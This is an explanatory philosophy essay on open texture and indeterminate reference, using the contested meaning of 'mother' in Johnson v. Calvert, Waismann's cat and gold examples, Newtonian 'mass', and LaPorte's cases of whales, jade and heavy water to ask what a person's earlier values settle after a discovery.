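# Open texture and the indeterminacy of value concepts after a discovery

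## How a discovery can leave a valued concept without a verdict

Open texture is the possibility that a word will meet cases which neither its established use nor the non-linguistic facts settle. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945 and thought that most empirical concepts, such as "cat" and "gold", have this feature. Value concepts, which an agent uses to say or think what it cares about, can have it too. Examples are "mother", "survival" and "pain". People form values with these concepts early, and later learn that features they had treated as one can occur separately. On one family of views, nothing in a person's earlier speech or thought settles how the concept applies to the new case, so there is no fact about what the person originally cared about in that case. Other philosophers hold that the answer existed all along, even if people had yet to find it or never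 could. The dispute belongs partly to the philosophy of language, which studies what words refer to, and partly to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose.

### One word and three women

Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy* (1996) explains open texture with the word "mother". Shapiro and Roberts quote and discuss the entry in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019). Blackburn says the word is not vague in everyday use, but technology may allow one woman to produce the ovum, another to carry the foetus to term and a third to rear the baby. He thinks it is then pointless to ask which of them is really the mother, because the word was never suited to deciding such cases.

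Blackburn was writing only about the word, but his example can be extended to values. Suppose that in 1950 a woman named Edith holds that children should stay with their mother. She formed this value from the families around her, and in all of them the woman who bore a child had also supplied the egg. Decades later she hears that a doctor can place one woman's embryo in another woman's womb. This is more an invention than a discovery in the strict sense, but it affects Edith's concept in the same way, by showing that features she had always met together can be separated.

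Shapiro and Roberts describe the problem as a failed presupposition. Speakers could safely assume that one woman filled all three roles, and the normal use of "mother" did not cover any other case. Shapiro and Roberts set aside adoptive mothers and stepmothers, and this exception matters because speakers in 1950 already knew that one woman may bear a child and another rear it, and had expressions for that. They had no rule for cases where one woman provides the ovum and another carries the child, because they had never needed one.

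The extension of a word or concept is the set of things to which it correctly applies, and in vitro fertilisation makes the extension of "mother" unclear only in some cases. Usually the doctor returns the embryo to the woman whose egg it came from, and she is clearly the mother despite the embryo's few days in a dish. The embryologist who brought egg and sperm together is clearly not the mother, even though the child would not exist without her work. But when one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth, the concept may neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply to either woman. The claim that a given woman is the mother is indeterminate if no fact settles it. This differs from a claim that some fact settles but whose truth nobody knows.

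### A court without a rule

In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the Supreme Court of California had to decide which of two women was a child's mother. Crispina Calvert could produce eggs but, after a hysterectomy, could not carry a child. In January 1990 Anna Johnson agreed, for $10,000, to carry an embryo made from Crispina's egg and her husband's sperm. The two sides fell out during the pregnancy, and each woman claimed to be the mother. The governing statute dated from 1975, when disputes over surrogacy were virtually unknown. It allowed a woman to establish motherhood by proving that she had given birth or by other means, which the court took to include blood tests. Each woman therefore had acceptable proof, but Californian law recognised only one natural mother for any child, and the majority found no clear preference in the statute for either kind of proof.

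Older law did not settle the question. According to a Latin maxim, gestation demonstrates who the mother is, but the majority noted that this is ambiguous. Giving birth might be what makes a woman the mother, or it might only be conclusive evidence of the genetic link that does. No court had needed to decide which, as long as the two always went together. The majority chose Crispina on the basis of intention, holding that the natural mother was the woman who had set out to bring about the birth of a child she meant to raise as her own. Justice Kennard dissented. She distinguished genetic, gestational and social motherhood, much as Blackburn later did, and objected that the law required a choice between the women but "provides no standards by which to make that decision". She would have decided the case by asking what was best for the child.

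Others in the same litigation thought that existing language had settled the case, though they disagreed about the answer. Johnson's lawyer argued that it "tortures the English language" to call a woman who was never pregnant a mother by the traditional definition, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. The court of appeal had earlier found the statutes "clear" in the opposite direction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appellate Court Rules Against O.C. Surrogate*. The linguist George Lakoff observed that when the several models behind a concept like "mother" diverge, people still feel a strong pull to treat one of them as the most important, according to the reading notes in Intertwingled's *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things*. Because people would feel that pull whether or not past usage had settled the question, each side's confidence is weak evidence that it was right.

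English law reached the opposite result from California's. In a 2006 judgment quoted in the Solicitors Journal's *Madonna complex*, Baroness Hale likewise listed genetic, gestational, and social and psychological parenthood as ways of being a natural parent. But a 1990 statute had already fixed who the legal mother was. 4PB, a set of barristers' chambers, summarises a later case in which a woman gave eggs to her female partner, who bore twins and was their mother under the statute. The difference between California and England fits the view that the older concept compelled neither result, but does not prove it. A court has to name a mother, a legislature may depart from ordinary meaning on purpose, and one of the two jurisdictions may have got the concept wrong.

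According to Shapiro and Roberts, a community faced with such cases can decide them one way or the other, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Some open texture may survive any of these remedies. Under the Californian test, for example, intention favours neither woman in a couple if both mean from the start to raise the child and one supplies the egg that the other carries. The remedies also don't settle what Edith cared about in 1950, because they only fix how people will speak from now on.

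### Sharpenings

A sharpening is one admissible way of making a concept precise that respects all the clear cases. "The woman who supplied the ovum" is a candidate sharpening of "mother", and so are "the woman who gave birth" and "the woman who rears the child". Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, builds on a standard treatment of indeterminacy in these terms, known as supervaluationism. One starts with the possible ways of assigning truth and falsity to claims and throws out those that get clear cases wrong, for instance any on which the embryologist is the mother. One also throws out assignments that break an obvious connection between cases. Williams's example is an assignment that counts a borderline patch of colour as red and an even redder patch as not red. What remains is a set *S* of sharpenings, none of which the facts select as uniquely correct. A claim is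 then

- determinately true if it is true on every sharpening in *S*;
- determinately false if it is false on every sharpening in *S*;
- indeterminate if it is true on some sharpenings in *S* and false on others.

If *S* has only one member, every claim is determinately true or determinately false, as in the classical picture. The scheme leaves open whether indeterminacy comes from language or from the world.

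Suppose now that Ada supplied the ovum, Beth gave birth, and Clara is rearing the child.

| Claim | Genetic sharpening | Gestational sharpening | Rearing sharpening | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada is the mother | true | false | false | indeterminate |
| Beth is the mother | false | true | false | indeterminate |
| Clara is the mother | false | false | true | indeterminate |
| The embryologist is the mother | false | false | false | determinately false |
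| Ada is the mother or she is not | true | true | true | determinately true |
| The child has exactly one mother | true | true | true | determinately true |

Tautologies of classical logic stay true, as the fifth row illustrates, because they are true on each sharpening. The last row looks stranger, because it is determinately true that the child has exactly one mother, yet no woman is determinately the child's mother. Each sharpening picks out one woman as the mother, but they don't all pick out the same woman.

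That last result also depends on which sharpenings one allows. Someone might count any woman who fills at least one of the roles as a mother, so that the child has three, or only a woman who fills all of them, so that it has none. Before one woman could supply the ovum and another give birth, speakers could accept that every child has exactly one mother and also that doing either was enough to be that mother. No sharpening preserves all of this for Ada, Beth and Clara. The definitions above determine what follows from a choice of *S*, but not which of the old beliefs about mothers a sharpening must keep, and people who agree about the logic can still disagree about that.

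This indeterminacy carries over to Edith's value. If she has to choose between leaving the child with Ada and leaving it with Beth, it is indeterminate which choice keeps the child with its mother, because Ada is the mother on the genetic sharpening and Beth is on the gestational one. Her value still gives a verdict in some cases. Sending the child to an institution, away from all three women, would part it from its mother on every sharpening in the table, so it would determinately go against what she values.

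Williams adds a measure of how far a claim is true. With finitely many sharpenings, the degree of truth of a claim *p* is the share of them on which it is true:

*k*(*p*) = (number of sharpenings in *S* on which *p* is true) / (number of sharpenings in *S*)

While *Johnson v. Calvert* was before the courts, Crispina, who had supplied the ovum, was also rearing the child under a temporary order. "Crispina is the mother" is therefore true on two of the three sharpenings in the table and has degree 2/3, while "Anna is the mother" has degree 1/3. If the rearing sharpening is left out because speakers had long distinguished adoptive mothers, each claim has degree 1/2. For infinite sets, Williams replaces counting with a measure that assigns weights to the sharpenings, but it is hard to see what in the past use of "mother" would determine those weights. This matters in practice because one rule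 for choosing under indeterminacy uses these degrees as probabilities.

### Not knowing, and nothing to know

Indeterminacy is easily confused with ignorance, because in both cases a person cannot give the answer. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, separates them with a pair of cases about a promise. In the version he takes from the philosophers Michael Smith and Frank Jackson, you know that some time ago, at a lively party, you indicated to Mary that you would vote for her as party president. You are fairly sure, but not certain, that you actually promised. You have since learned that her rival Fred has much better policies.

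In Williams's own version, you remember exactly what you said. Your words were ambiguous, and you were a borderline case of being too drunk to bind yourself. You know all the underlying facts, but they do not settle whether you made a promise.

A sober friend who overheard the conversation could help if you had forgotten what you said, but if you remember your words and they are a borderline case of a promise, the friend could only repeat what you already know. Williams observes that wondering, hoping and gathering evidence seem out of place when you know there is no fact to wonder about. The same distinction applies to the mother example. If a clinic has lost its records and nobody can say which of two women supplied an embryo, a blood test will answer the question. In *Johnson v. Calvert*, the test had excluded Anna as the genetic mother and both sides accepted the result. The majority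 remarked that the factual basis of each woman's claim was obvious, but they still had to decide who the mother was.

Epistemicists reject the contrast. They hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary which people cannot locate, so a borderline promise either was a promise or was not. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, argues that people cannot locate the boundary because of how usage fixes meaning. As Williams reports the argument, the boundary depends on how the whole community uses the word, and slightly different usage would have moved it, so a correct guess about a borderline case could too easily have been wrong to count as knowledge. If this holds for "mother", there was a fact in 1950 about whether the word applied to a woman like Crispina or to one like Anna. Edith's predicament is then ordinary uncertainty, and advice for people who have forgotten their promises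 would serve her too.

Epistemicists and supervaluationists can agree on the list of candidate meanings but disagree about whether one of them is the correct one. With a word like "red", it is easy to picture small shifts in usage moving a boundary along a row of shades. "Mother" is a harder case for the epistemicist, who has to say which details of how people spoke in 1950 determined whether the word meant the woman who provides the ovum or the woman who carries the child, when no speaker had yet had reason to tell the two apart.

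Edith's case raises three questions, and the answer to each affects the next. Before anyone met such a case, had past usage, or something speakers did not know about, already settled which woman counts as the mother? Did Edith care about whoever the word "mother" correctly applies to, or about something she had always found in mothers, such as the bond of a pregnancy or a tie of blood? And if neither the word nor what she cares about determines which woman her value favours, what should she do when both ask for the child?

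## Waismann's argument that concepts are never fully bounded

Friedrich Waismann held that past usage of most words for things in the world doesn't settle whether they apply in cases like Edith's. He had belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who tied the meaning of statements to observation, and he worked with Ludwig Wittgenstein until 1936. He was at Oxford by 1945, when he contributed the paper "Verifiability" to a symposium. In German, he called the idea *die Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. The philosopher William Kneale suggested "open texture" as the English version, according to Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*.

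### A giant cat and a radiating metal

Waismann was arguing against what Shapiro and Roberts call a crude form of verificationism, on which a statement has meaning only if observations could establish it conclusively. He was also arguing against the phenomenalists, as Ogleznev notes. They thought that any statement about a material object could be translated into statements about sense experience. Waismann asks both groups what would establish that there is a cat next door.

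Waismann imagines going into the next room and seeing a cat, which he could also touch, pat and get to purr. But suppose the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Should he then say that it was a cat with extraordinary properties, or that a new species had come into being? People have never needed a rule for such cases, and Waismann thinks their use of "cat" doesn't supply one.

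Waismann's argument seems harder to make for "gold", because a chemist of his day could define it by its spectral lines. He imagines a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but emits a new sort of radiation. He answers the objection that such things do not happen by saying that they might, which is enough to show that nobody can rule out every situation that would force a change in the definition.

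His explanation is that people introduce a concept and "limit it in some directions". They distinguish gold from certain other metals and from alloys, and they stop once the distinction serves their needs. There are always other directions in which nobody has drawn a limit. A longer definition doesn't help, because each addition deals only with possibilities that somebody has thought of. Laid out in order, the argument runs:

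1. Any description of a thing is incomplete, because the thing can always have some further feature that the description omits.
2. A definition of an empirical term is therefore incomplete too, since it sorts things only by the features its authors had in mind.
3. So there could be things that the definition neither includes nor excludes.
4. Nobody can conclusively verify a statement that uses the term, because the thing in question might turn out to be one of these.

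Waismann exempted mathematical concepts from open texture. A rule that starts with the first number and keeps adding one completely defines the natural numbers, and he described such concepts as having a closed texture. Philosophers still disagree about how far open texture extends. Vecht (2020), in *Open texture clarified*, argues that every concept has it except mathematical concepts with an algebraic definition.

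The fourth step, which mattered most to Waismann, was directed against complete verificationism. Margalit remarked in *Open Texture* (1979) that nobody defended that view any longer. For values, the third step is the one that matters. Shapiro and Roberts define open texture without mentioning verification. They require only that there could be an object for which established use and the non-linguistic facts leave open whether the word applies.

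The words "could be" mean that a term can have open texture before any unsettled case arises. If "mother" has open texture now, it already had it in 1850, when no doctor could move an embryo from one woman to another. "Established use" includes any attempt to stipulate what the word means. If Edith had written down a definition of "mother" in 1950, that definition would count as part of the established use, and it might still have left the later case open.

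### Gaps and mistakes

Hanoch Ben-Yami traces the idea back to Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025). Waismann published first, but he had seen drafts of Wittgenstein's book and heard him present related ideas, and Ben-Yami finds that one of Waismann's key examples derives closely from Wittgenstein's work. The likeness is clear in section 80 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where someone goes to fetch a chair and it disappears. It comes back, solid to the touch, and later seems to disappear again. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules for calling such a thing a chair. His further questions imply that we don't miss those rules when we use the word, and that it has meaning without them.

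Ben-Yami charges Waismann with failing to distinguish semantic points, about what a word applies to, from epistemic ones, about what people can know. The cat passage shows how the two might be confused. Waismann asks whether, after patting the cat and hearing it purr, he can be absolutely certain that his statement was true. One reason he can't be is that he may have made a mistake. If the thing on the rug is a machine, it was never a cat, and "cat" could still have a sharp boundary. But if the animal revives from death, he may know everything about it and still have no answer to whether it is a cat, so only this possibility concerns the meaning of the word.

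Waismann could have distinguished incomplete verification from incomplete definition using his own views. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody can verify it by going through all the numbers, yet Waismann held that its concepts have a closed texture. On his account, a statement can resist complete verification even though its terms are fully defined, so he can't infer a gap in meaning from a failure of verification alone.

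We can separate a gap from a mistake by imagining an observer who knows every non-linguistic fact. This observer could classify the machine, but a gap would leave even this observer without an answer. J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher, described how we might react to such a case. Suppose we have made sure that a bird is a real goldfinch, and it then explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. In the passage Ogleznev quotes, Austin says that we would not conclude we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch. Instead, he says, "we don't know what to say".

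Being lost for words is some evidence of a gap, but we would also expect it if the word had a boundary that nobody could locate, as epistemicists believe. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number instead of its spectrum, yet Shapiro and Roberts remark that intuitively the concept has stayed the same. If so, a new definition may correct an old one without filling any gap. Waismann's radiating metal would be gold if its atoms had 79 protons, whatever chemists in 1945 might have said. Many philosophers hold that words for natural kinds have fixed extensions in this way.

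Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. People also learn words from samples and by training, and the nature of the samples may settle cases that no definition mentions. An incomplete definition therefore may not show that the concept itself leaves anything open.

A possible surprise therefore shows that people may be wrong and that their definitions may need changing. To show that a word's meaning is incomplete, the argument also needs the premise that only people's definitions and habits fix how the word applies to the surprising thing. That premise is doubtful for "gold" but more plausible for artefact words such as "chair" and "house". Shapiro and Roberts think these words intuitively have open texture, though they take no side on the metaphysics behind natural kinds. The premise also has some plausibility for "mother". The biological facts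 in *Johnson v. Calvert* were undisputed, and it is hard to think of a hidden one that a laboratory might still have uncovered. So Waismann's argument survives the charge, but one has to make it separately for each word, and it does not by itself establish that most empirical concepts have gaps.

### Open texture and vagueness

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. He called a word vague if people actually use it in a fluctuating way, and gave "heap" and "pink" as examples. The word "gold" can have open texture even if people use it quite steadily. He wrote, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot."

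Shapiro and Roberts illustrate how a rule can remove vagueness with an agreement to call a man tall if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres. This rule settles every borderline case because they all lie on a single, known scale. No rule could do the same for "gold", because nobody knows what kind of doubtful case will arise next.

The contrast is weaker for a single gap that someone has already found. If the radiating metal turned up tomorrow, chemists could agree to count it as gold, and this would be no harder than agreeing on a height. The rule for "tall" also has gaps of its own. Most people are about a centimetre taller in the morning than at night, so a man near the cutoff could change from tall to not tall within a day, until someone added a rule about when to measure him. Shapiro and Roberts make the general point about legal and scientific definitions. When lawyers replace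 "home" with "domicile", they get a term precise enough for their purposes, but they can never be certain that they have ruled out all indeterminacy.

People can close a known gap in either a vague word or an open-textured one, but they can't protect either against gaps nobody has imagined. Once a case has come up, a borderline tall man and a piece of radiating metal may be in the same position, with the relevant word true of each on some ways of making it precise and false on others. Ogleznev defends a firmer distinction. Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness, and Ogleznev argues that this possibility is no more a type of vagueness than the possibility of error is a type of error. That is a fair point about words, since being liable to gaps differs from having one, but it gives no reason to think that the unsettled cases differ in kind.

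Ben-Yami rejects both the description of open texture as possible vagueness and the account of vagueness as fluctuating use. The latter has an easy counterexample, since someone might use "heap" with complete consistency, hesitating over the same piles every time, and the word would still be vague.

The difference seems to lie mainly in whether people can foresee the gap, but that matters a good deal to someone who holds a value. Suppose a man believes that the state should help the poor. He has met people who were neither clearly poor nor clearly not, and he can settle on an income threshold before the next such person applies for help. His past hesitations also give some evidence of which thresholds he would accept. Edith in 1950 had never hesitated between the woman who supplied the egg and the woman who gave birth, because in every case she had met they were the same woman. She could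 not have prepared a rule, and her earlier judgements give her much less evidence of which rule she would accept.

### Failed presuppositions and their repair

Waismann's cat example involves a failed presupposition, as "mother" does, because people who talk about cats assume that cats don't swell to the size of a house or come back from the dead. Shapiro and Roberts don't claim that every case of open texture arises this way.

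Such an assumption can easily stay hidden. Two neighbours in 1950 might understand the word "mother" differently, one as the woman whose egg became the child and the other as the woman who gave birth. They would still agree about every mother in the street, so neither would correct the other or have occasion to notice the difference. Their agreement is no evidence about which rule the word follows, and they would have agreed just as completely if it followed neither.

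None of this makes Edith's value confused. Shapiro and Roberts distinguish clarity from precision. Speakers use a word clearly if it is defined well enough for the situations they are talking about. A word is precise if it has a determinate extension in every possible situation, and they think very few words outside mathematics are precise. "Mother" was clear in 1950 without being precise. Wittgenstein makes a similar point in *Philosophical Investigations*. He can easily imagine a man who checks for an abyss behind his front door before stepping out, but this doesn't make Wittgenstein doubt what is behind his own door. He holds that an explanation has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every one that somebody can imagine.

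When the presupposition fails, the community can decide the case, let the word take on several senses, or coin new words. Each response would affect Edith's sentence "Children should stay with their mother" differently.

Suppose people decide that the mother is the woman who gives birth. Edith's sentence now requires that the child stay with Beth, whereas the opposite decision would have required that the child stay with Ada. People may have only wanted to keep birth certificates simple, without considering where children should live. If Edith goes on living by her sentence, she lets their decision settle where the child should live, and she may not notice because the wording of her sentence hasn't changed.

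If "mother" takes on several senses, a geneticist asking about inherited disease may use it for the woman who supplied the egg, while a midwife uses it for the woman in labour. Shapiro and Roberts expect the choice of sense to depend sometimes on a particular group's interests. Edith's sentence then has two readings, so two people can agree with it and still want the child in different homes. Edith could accept one reading or both, but if she accepts both, she has a conflict whenever the two women live apart.

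Once people speak of genetic mothers and gestational mothers, and have stopped using plain "mother" for these cases, Edith has to restate what she believes. She can then see that she is making a choice, which she might have missed if the community had simply decided the case. But she can't use the new vocabulary to settle that choice, because neither term is marked as the replacement for "mother".

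### Whether the meaning has changed

Waismann came to doubt that there is a sharp answer to which of these repairs keeps the word's old meaning, so we may not be able to rank them that way. Between 1949 and 1953 he published six papers called "Analytic-Synthetic", which Shapiro and Roberts discuss at length. The series is about analytic sentences, which are supposed to be true simply because of what their words mean. He never finished it, and the last paper ends with a promise of more.

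Waismann asks, for example, whether it is analytic that pain cannot be measured, and whether the word "pain" would change its meaning if someone introduced a way of measuring it. He answers that there are no precise rules for using words like "pain", so to ask whether the meaning has changed is "to operate with too blurred an expression". Suppose a nurse who wants her patients to be in less pain is given a gauge whose readings sometimes differ from what the patients tell her, and she starts to go by the gauge. If Waismann is right, there may be no fact about whether she still means the same thing by "pain", and she can't appeal to sameness of meaning to show that she has kept her old value.

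Waismann also thought that when people call a sentence analytic, they are often making their language more precise rather than reporting a fact about it. This casts some doubt on the argument by Anna Johnson's lawyer that a woman who was never pregnant cannot be a mother by the traditional definition. He presented this as a fact about English, but on Waismann's account it may have been closer to a proposal to keep pregnancy as the test for motherhood now that the different tests no longer identified the same woman.

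Some discoveries require more than deciding whether a word applies to a new case. Before Einstein, physicists treated simultaneity as a relation between two events. Einstein showed that it also depends on a frame of reference, so two events can be simultaneous in one frame and not in another. Asking whether two distant explosions were simultaneous, without specifying a frame, was therefore an incomplete question. Waismann did not think Einstein had uncovered an ambiguity already present in the language, because "simultaneous" had only one use in 1905.

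## Words with several candidate referents before a discovery

Einstein's theory affected the word "mass" as well as "simultaneous". In Newton's mechanics one number, a body's mass, relates force to acceleration, momentum to velocity, and kinetic energy to the square of velocity. San José State University's *The Ambiguity of Relativistic Mass* explains that physicists took mass to be an intrinsic property of a body because the same value satisfied all three relations. After 1905 they learned that no single value satisfies all three at high speeds.

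### Newton's "mass"

Relativity contains two quantities that might be what Newton called "mass". A body's rest mass, or proper mass, is the mass it has for an observer moving along with it. Its relativistic mass is its total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, and this grows as the body moves faster relative to the observer:

relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

At 0.6 of the speed of light, √(1 − v²/c²) = √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1/0.8 = 1.25 kg.

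In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field asked which of the two quantities Newton had meant by "mass", and answered that no fact determines this. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, Newtonians' "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity but partially referred to both. A word partially refers to several candidates when it doesn't pick out one of them.

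We can test the two candidates on the moving body, whose momentum is 0.75, measured in kilograms times the speed of light. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity. This gives the correct value if "mass" means relativistic mass (1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75), but not if it means rest mass (1 × 0.6 = 0.6). But Newton also held that a body has the same mass however fast it moves. This is false of relativistic mass, which is 1 kg for an observer travelling with the body and 1.25 kg for one who watches it fly past.

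Newtonians also believed that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. McQueen (2015), in *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment*, points out that this is false in special relativity. He must mean rest mass, because relativistic mass is additive, as *The Mass of the Gravitational Field* (2018) notes. Suppose two of our bodies, with rest masses of 1 kg, fly apart in opposite directions, each at 0.6 of the speed of light. Their relativistic masses total 2.5 kg. Because their momenta cancel, the pair considered as one system also has a rest mass of 2.5 kg, whereas the rest masses of the two bodies add up to only 2 kg.

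| Newtonian sentence | "Mass" as relativistic mass | "Mass" as rest mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | true | false |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | false | true |
| The mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts | true | false |
| Kinetic energy is half of mass times velocity squared | false | false |
| Of two bodies moving alike, the one with more mass needs more force for the same acceleration | true | true |

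The fourth sentence is false whether "mass" means relativistic mass or rest mass. The body's kinetic energy is 0.25, in kilograms times the speed of light squared, but Newton's formula gives 0.225 with relativistic mass and 0.18 with rest mass.

Each candidate supplies one sharpening of "mass", so the earlier definitions of determinate truth and falsity apply. The first two sentences in the table are each indeterminate, but their conjunction is false on both readings and therefore determinately false. Newton made a mistake in believing both, but there is no fact about which belief was mistaken.

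Newton's statement that the Sun has more mass than the Earth is true on both readings of "mass", so partial reference lets us count it as true. We could not do so if we said that "mass" referred to nothing because no quantity behaves entirely as Newton supposed. One could instead choose whichever candidate makes more of Newton's sentences true, but the choice would depend on which sentences one counts and how much weight one gives to each.

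Newton could not have noticed that relativistic mass and rest mass are different quantities. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 km per second, the relativistic mass of a one-kilogram body exceeds its rest mass by about five millionths of a gram.

Conservation of mass is harder to put in the table, because choosing rest mass as the referent doesn't settle whether the old sentence "mass is conserved" is true. In Physics Today's *Whence the Force of F = ma*, the physicist Frank Wilczek describes conservation of mass as a principle that "isn't really true". Yet according to *The Mass of the Gravitational Field*, an isolated system ends any process with the same relativistic mass and the same proper (rest) mass as it had at the start. The two statements are compatible because one can measure the rest mass of a whole system or add up the rest masses of its parts. When an electron and a positron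 annihilate to produce two photons, the rest mass of the whole system stays the same, but the sum over the parts falls to zero because neither photon has rest mass.

Field described the next step as refinement, in which later speakers keep using the word but for only one of the candidates. Physicists now generally use plain "mass" for rest mass, so they are right when they say that a body's mass does not depend on its speed. That doesn't make the same sentence determinately true when Newton used it. A refinement also may not be final. *From Mass to Energy-Momentum* (2026) discusses a view on which mass loses its central place in field theory, where the basic quantity is energy-momentum.

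Field gave a more everyday example in a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, nobody distinguished an object's mass from its weight, and people compared objects almost entirely at the surface of the Earth. Their phrase "heavier than" could have meant either "has more mass than" or "weighs more than". Gravity on the Moon is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, so a 3 kg rock on the Moon has three times the mass of a 1 kg rock on Earth but only about half its weight. Nothing in how people used the phrase before Newton seems to determine which of these rocks is "heavier".

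Cases like these may be unusual. Papineau (1996) agrees that scientists do not define their theoretical terms precisely, but argues that this does not normally make their reference indeterminate. Several rough definitions can all pick out the same thing. But the definitions of "mass" by momentum and by constancy pick out different quantities. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes testing whether a physics term's referent can be specified within the range of conditions where the theory is accurate. "Mass" might well pass, since Newton's mechanics is accurate at low speeds. But the two quantities are almost equal at those speeds, so passing the test would give little help in choosing between them.

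### Discovering a fact and refining a word

LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, makes a similar argument about the names of kinds of animals and substances, which people care about for their own sake more than they do about mass. He argues that the sentence "whales are not fish" was vague as earlier speakers used it, and that scientists made it true by refining the word "fish". He opposes the view that biologists discovered that whales are mammals and not fish, so that earlier speakers who called whales "fish" were simply wrong. LaPorte accepts that biologists discovered a great deal about whales, but he denies that they found the sentence to have been true all along.

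On the causal theory of reference associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, samples help to fix what a kind term refers to. LaPorte thinks the theory works well when someone introduces a term carefully. In 1905, for example, Henry Fairfield Osborn published the name *Tyrannosaurus rex* for the species a certain fossil belonged to. The fossil was also a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing, but none of these is a species, so the name couldn't refer to them. Many words aren't introduced so carefully. Scientists may then find that the samples belong to several kinds, each a plausible referent. LaPorte thinks they often respond by refining the term in light of information that nobody could have anticipated when it was coined.

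Aristotle recorded that whales and dolphins breathe air and suckle their young, and whalers who cut up the animals could see their lungs. Before the nineteenth century, though, nobody knew how whales had evolved. "Fish" might have applied to any animal that lives in water and swims with fins, which would include whales, or only to those that also breathe through gills, which would exclude them. Learning about ancestry does not obviously favour the narrower meaning. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, yet people still call it a fish. According to a review of LaPorte's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, experts decided that whales were not fish "for whatever reason" and persuaded the public to agree.

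The facts limited scientists' choice. In a 2004 review with the same title as the book, Levy explains that on LaPorte's view scientists could have counted whales as fish, excluded them, or concluded that "fish" does not name a natural kind. They could not correctly have decided that whales were rodents. Levy gives the same account of monotremes, such as the platypus, which produce milk but lay eggs. Their discovery revealed an unsuspected vagueness in "mammal", which biologists could have resolved either way.

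**Jade.** Chinese craftsmen had carved nephrite for thousands of years before they encountered jadeite, a mineral that looks much like it. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, while jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. The craftsmen didn't know this chemistry, but they were so familiar with nephrite that they immediately recognised jadeite as a different stone. They could have continued to use their word for jade only for nephrite, or applied it to any stone with the look and feel they prized. After a period of debate, they extended it to jadeite.

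This is LaPorte's version of the history, as Levy reports it. Putnam believed that the Chinese applied the word to both minerals from the beginning. If he was right, jadeite was among the original samples, and the example is not evidence of how a word applies to a new substance.

Levy also doubts that LaPorte's version proves as much as he wants. The Chinese sometimes marked the difference between the two stones, so calling both "jade" may be like calling koalas "bears", which doesn't make koalas members of the bear family. To answer Levy, LaPorte would need evidence that buyers and carvers treated jadeite as real jade, and did not just find the name convenient.

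**Heavy water.** In 1932 Harold Urey and two colleagues announced the discovery of deuterium, an isotope of hydrogen with about twice the usual mass. Its nucleus has a neutron as well as the single proton of ordinary hydrogen. Heavy water is water made with deuterium. It freezes at nearly 4 °C, and it can kill an animal if it replaces enough of the ordinary water in the animal's body. People had always drunk traces of it, since about 150 in every million hydrogen atoms in nature are deuterium, but nobody had encountered it in concentrated form. "Water" could have covered the compound with any isotope of hydrogen, or only the compound with the ordinary one. Chemists chose to count the new liquid as a kind of water. LaPorte thinks they could equally have excluded it, and he imagines a planet with an ocean of heavy water, which visitors from Earth call "dwater" and do not classify as water.

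### Replies on behalf of stable reference

*Dwatery ocean* (Massimi 2012) answers the heavy water example by arguing first that "dwater" never had the same scientific standing as "heavy water". Chemists classify elements by atomic number, the number of protons, and deuterium has the same atomic number as ordinary hydrogen. Deuterium oxide is also so scarce in natural water that nobody on Earth had a sample to name separately. Massimi claims only that the present periodic table does not classify isotopic varieties as different substances, not that doing so is inconceivable.

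Her second argument is about whether kind terms are projectible, meaning that they support inferences from examined cases to unexamined ones. "Copper" is projectible because chemists who have tested some copper can predict how the rest will conduct electricity. Massimi argues that "dwater" is not projectible unless one assumes that containing deuterium oxide is necessary and sufficient for being dwater. But LaPorte is supposed to avoid this sort of assumption, because he denies that chemical composition alone had already fixed the reference of "water".

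The first argument is strong for chemists in 1932. They had adopted atomic number as their standard before anyone isolated deuterium, so they already had a rule that covered the new case. It is less clear what the rule implies about the word "water" as used by a cook in 1800 who had never heard of isotopes. The second argument is weaker, because even if "heavy water" makes for better predictions, that shows only that chemists had a good reason to choose the term, not that they had no choice.

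Hendry's reply does cover earlier speakers. He argues that chemists used element names intending to name substances that could survive chemical change and be components of other substances. Those intentions gave "hydrogen" and "oxygen" determinate extensions before anyone knew about nuclear charge, so later findings about what belongs in those extensions were discoveries. He points out that atomic weight would be a poor rival standard because atoms of different elements can have the same weight. Argon and potassium both have an isotope of weight 40, yet argon is an inert gas and potassium is a metal that reacts violently with water.

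If Hendry is right, "hydrogen" already applied to deuterium in 1800. But "water" is much older than chemistry, and the people who used it for something they drank and washed in needn't have shared the chemists' intention. LaPorte, as Massimi reports in a note, has another reason for doubting that composition settles what counts as water. Putnam had suggested that water may contain up to 20% impurities. The Great Salt Lake contains 28%, and a threshold high enough to count the lake as water would also count a tomato or a human infant.

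In *Water has a microstructural essence after all*, Hoefer and Martí (2018) defend the Kripke-Putnam approach against more recent critics. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* replies more cautiously, conceding that the reference of a kind term could change but holding that nobody has conclusively established that such changes happen.

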